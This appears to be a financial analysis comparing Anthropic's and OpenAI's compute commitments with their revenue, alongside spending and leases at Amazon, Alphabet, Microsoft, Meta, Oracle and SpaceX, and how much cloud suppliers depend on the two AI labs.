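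OpenAI's capacity figures overlap, as Anthropic's do. Its Oracle contracts cover 6 GW, most of it still in development. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, puts OpenAI's planned purchases from Nvidia at about 12 GW through 2030. Some of those chips will presumably go into Oracle's buildings, so adding the two figures would count some capacity twice. OpenAI also hopes to build a 10 GW site in southern Ohio, but it may need Nvidia to guarantee up to $250 billion of the debt.

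### Payments due by 2030 compared with revenue

In the best outside estimate of OpenAI's bills, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, puts the cost of known contracts at $614 billion through 2030 if everything runs on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Late construction, canceled projects or changes in hardware orders could reduce or delay that spending.

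| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | $614 billion |
| Annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | Nearly $50 billion |
| Years of current revenue owed | 6.6 | About 12 |

Relative to revenue, OpenAI's commitments are almost twice as large as Anthropic's. The periods differ slightly, because Anthropic's amount starts in October 2026 and Moerdler's figure for OpenAI may include money it has already paid. Even if OpenAI had already paid $50 billion, the remainder would equal about 11 years of its revenue.

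The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales of Claude through cloud partners, while OpenAI excludes sales of its models through such partners. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Financial Times report that some investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue up to about $70 billion to match Anthropic's method. By that figure, OpenAI owes a little less than nine years of revenue.

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also count different types of commitment. Moerdler assumes that OpenAI uses everything it has signed for, but Anthropic's schedule seems to include only the part of the SpaceX deal that it can't cancel, and it leaves out the additional TPUs for 2028 to 2031. If Anthropic keeps the SpaceX capacity until May 2029 and three-quarters of the cost of those TPUs falls due by the end of 2030, its bill would be about $620 billion to $640 billion, or a little over nine years of revenue.

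With both adjustments, Anthropic and OpenAI are about level. Anthropic still has an advantage because it can exit the SpaceX deal. It also has more freedom after 2030, when its required payments fall to an average of $30 billion a year. Moerdler expects OpenAI's yearly spending, by contrast, to keep rising to a peak of $184 billion in 2031.

### Altman's doubts about the pace of building

On November 16, at an event held by the news company Semafor, Altman said many chipmakers were planning to sell most of their output to OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they were talking to their own suppliers while "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". Duprey reports that Altman still expects demand for compute to grow in the long term. He was concerned that supply and demand might not match over shorter periods, because several chipmakers could be counting on the same order.

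Altman has made a similar criticism of neoclouds. 华尔街见闻's *Altman：算力需求再旺，也撑不起这样的疯狂扩张* reports his view that some of them plan enormous capacity without enough revenue or buyers, and that if those plans fail, the damage could spread to the whole industry. He said OpenAI's own investments were different because they were backed by clear demand and profits.

The claim about profits is hard to accept from a company that expects to use up $278 billion of cash by 2030. The claim about demand has more support. In September, a person familiar with OpenAI's figures told the New York Times that the company was still very short of compute.

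Altman's remarks don't amount to a plan to spend less. A glut would lower the price OpenAI pays for new compute, but it could also bankrupt suppliers that OpenAI depends on and make lenders more reluctant to finance its Ohio site.

### What Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend

The four largest builders of data centers expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). OpenAI forecast in July that it would spend about that much on all its compute through 2030. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

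OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their computing capacity. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that OpenAI had no debt and spent just $46 million on property and equipment in a quarter. Amazon, at its third-quarter rate, spends that much in less than an hour and a half.

A data center owner that loses a customer still has the building and chips, so it can look for another customer or use the servers itself. It can also cut next year's construction budget when demand weakens, while a tenant with a minimum commitment must still pay that minimum.

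Adding Amazon's spending on the New Carlisle campus to Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon counts some of the same money twice. Suppose a cloud company spends $40 billion on a data center and an AI company agrees to pay $60 billion to use it for six years. Adding the two figures gives $100 billion, but the AI company pays only $60 billion, and $40 billion of that repays the construction cost.

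The same money can be counted more times when the chain of suppliers is longer. Microsoft has agreed to pay Nscale up to about $43.8 billion for computing services through 2033. If Microsoft uses some of that computing capacity for OpenAI, part of the money will appear in Nscale's order backlog, in Microsoft's commitments and in OpenAI's commitments.

Even the owners' figures aren't fully comparable. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean 2026, results table) shows that Microsoft's $45.2 billion of third-quarter capital spending includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, while Amazon's 2026 forecast counts only cash.

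### Whether only Google has promised more

Press reports have ranked Anthropic's commitments second only to Google's, which is probably right among companies that publish such figures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its latest quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), about 20% more than Anthropic's total.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of the combined commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Without Alphabet, the total is roughly $2 trillion. One of the other four would need almost half of that to pass Anthropic, which is possible but unlikely.

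The ranking leaves out OpenAI, which might rank above Anthropic if its leases were public. It also depends on how each company defines purchase commitments, and Alphabet, Meta and Amazon define them differently (Sean 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*).

Leases not yet commenced are a narrower category but allow a closer comparison. Anthropic had an estimated $451.2 billion of them at the end of September, and Amazon had $165 billion. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion, so Anthropic's leases equal roughly a third of that.

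Anthropic's lease total is so large partly because the company leases chips as well as buildings. Amazon and Google buy most of their chips, so they count that cost as capital spending instead. AIStockWire adds that some of Anthropic's leases can end early or depend on conditions, such as the landlord getting permits or financing. Anthropic may therefore never owe the full $451.2 billion.

Alphabet can also meet its commitments more easily than Anthropic, because it earns most of its money from search advertising. If demand for AI fell, Alphabet could use that income to pay for unused data centers, while Anthropic has no other business to rely on.

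### SpaceX as builder and landlord

SpaceX builds data centers for its own AI work and also rents them out. Its construction costs are capital spending, like Amazon's, and the rent Anthropic pays it is revenue. A total that included both the construction costs and the rent would count the Colossus 1 data center twice.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the research firm Synergy ranked SpaceX among the ten largest providers of cloud infrastructure services for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic entered the same list, even though it rents most of its servers. Adding the two companies' sales can count the same money twice, because Anthropic pays SpaceX some of what customers pay to use Claude.

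The table compares the main figures. Empty cells mean there is no comparable public number. Revenue for Amazon and Alphabet covers only their cloud businesses.

| Company | What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Gigawatts | Annualized revenue | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | To 2045 | At least 14.8 in the September tally | $68 billion | November 10 |
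| OpenAI | Signed contracts, without building leases | $730.4 billion | Mostly five to eight years | 30 planned by 2030 | Nearly $50 billion | November 14 |
| Alphabet | Commitments in its quarterly filing | $1.08 trillion | Past 2031 | | $123 billion | September 30 |
| Alphabet | Capital spending | $195 billion to $205 billion | 2026 | | | October |
| Amazon | Leases not yet commenced | $165 billion | | | $184 billion | September 30 |
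| Amazon | Capital spending | About $220 billion | 2026 | | | October |
| Microsoft | Capital spending | About $170 billion | 2026 | | | October |
| Meta | Capital spending | $135 billion to $145 billion | 2026 | | | October |
| SpaceX | Rent it could receive from Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | | | October 26 |

### How much suppliers depend on two customers

OpenAI and Anthropic account for close to 40% of the combined order backlogs of Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's cloud business and Google Cloud. A backlog is the value of signed orders that a supplier hasn't yet delivered. The shares below are rough because each is a contract's full value divided by the current backlog, and the suppliers have already delivered part of some contracts.

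| Supplier | Backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Share from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $250 billion | $44.9 billion | 44% |
| Oracle | $664 billion | $300 billion | | 45% |
| Amazon's cloud business | $578 billion | $138 billion | $110.0 billion | 43% |
| Google Cloud | $560.8 billion | | $121.3 billion | 22% |
| CoreWeave | $104 billion | Up to $22.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 28% |
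| Nscale | $103.4 billion | | Up to $44.6 billion | 43% |

Nscale's backlog figure comes from its September registration statement and is about twice the $51 billion that The Energy Mag reported, so Nscale depends less on Anthropic than it would if the backlog were $51 billion. But the Microsoft contract makes up another 42% of the backlog, so Anthropic and Microsoft together still account for most of Nscale's orders.

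If OpenAI took only half of what it has signed for, Oracle would lose about $150 billion of orders, or 23% of its backlog. Microsoft would lose 18%, Amazon 12% and CoreWeave 11%. A similar cutback by Anthropic would cost its largest suppliers less, because it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments. OpenAI's suppliers may have the same protection, but their documents don't show it.

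The largest cloud companies could probably absorb a cutback while compute is scarce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google said in late October that they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers were signing contracts for it, so other customers would take many of the servers. Moerdler also sees little near-term contract risk for them, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks specialized compute companies would have more trouble if the shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing and need to keep their servers rented.

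Oracle is more exposed than the other large companies. Its contract with OpenAI would bring in $38 billion to $60 billion a year if it runs for five to eight years, compared with total revenue of $67.4 billion in Oracle's last fiscal year. Oracle is spending heavily before that money arrives. Its capital spending that year was $55.7 billion and its free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion, and it plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. It has some protection because $75 billion of its backlog involves customers that pay in advance or supply their own GPUs.

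On October 8, investors saw on a small scale how a cutback might affect suppliers' shares. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%. Most of the difference between the two revenue figures came from how revenue was defined, and no supplier had announced a canceled order. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the timing alone doesn't prove the report caused the falls.

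A cutback would reach chipmakers with firm orders later than it would reach cloud companies. Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its memory shipments for fiscal 2027, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, says its 2027 output is nearly sold out. But Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs that it supports financially. If one of those labs ran short of money, Nvidia could lose chip sales and have to pay some of the lab's debts.
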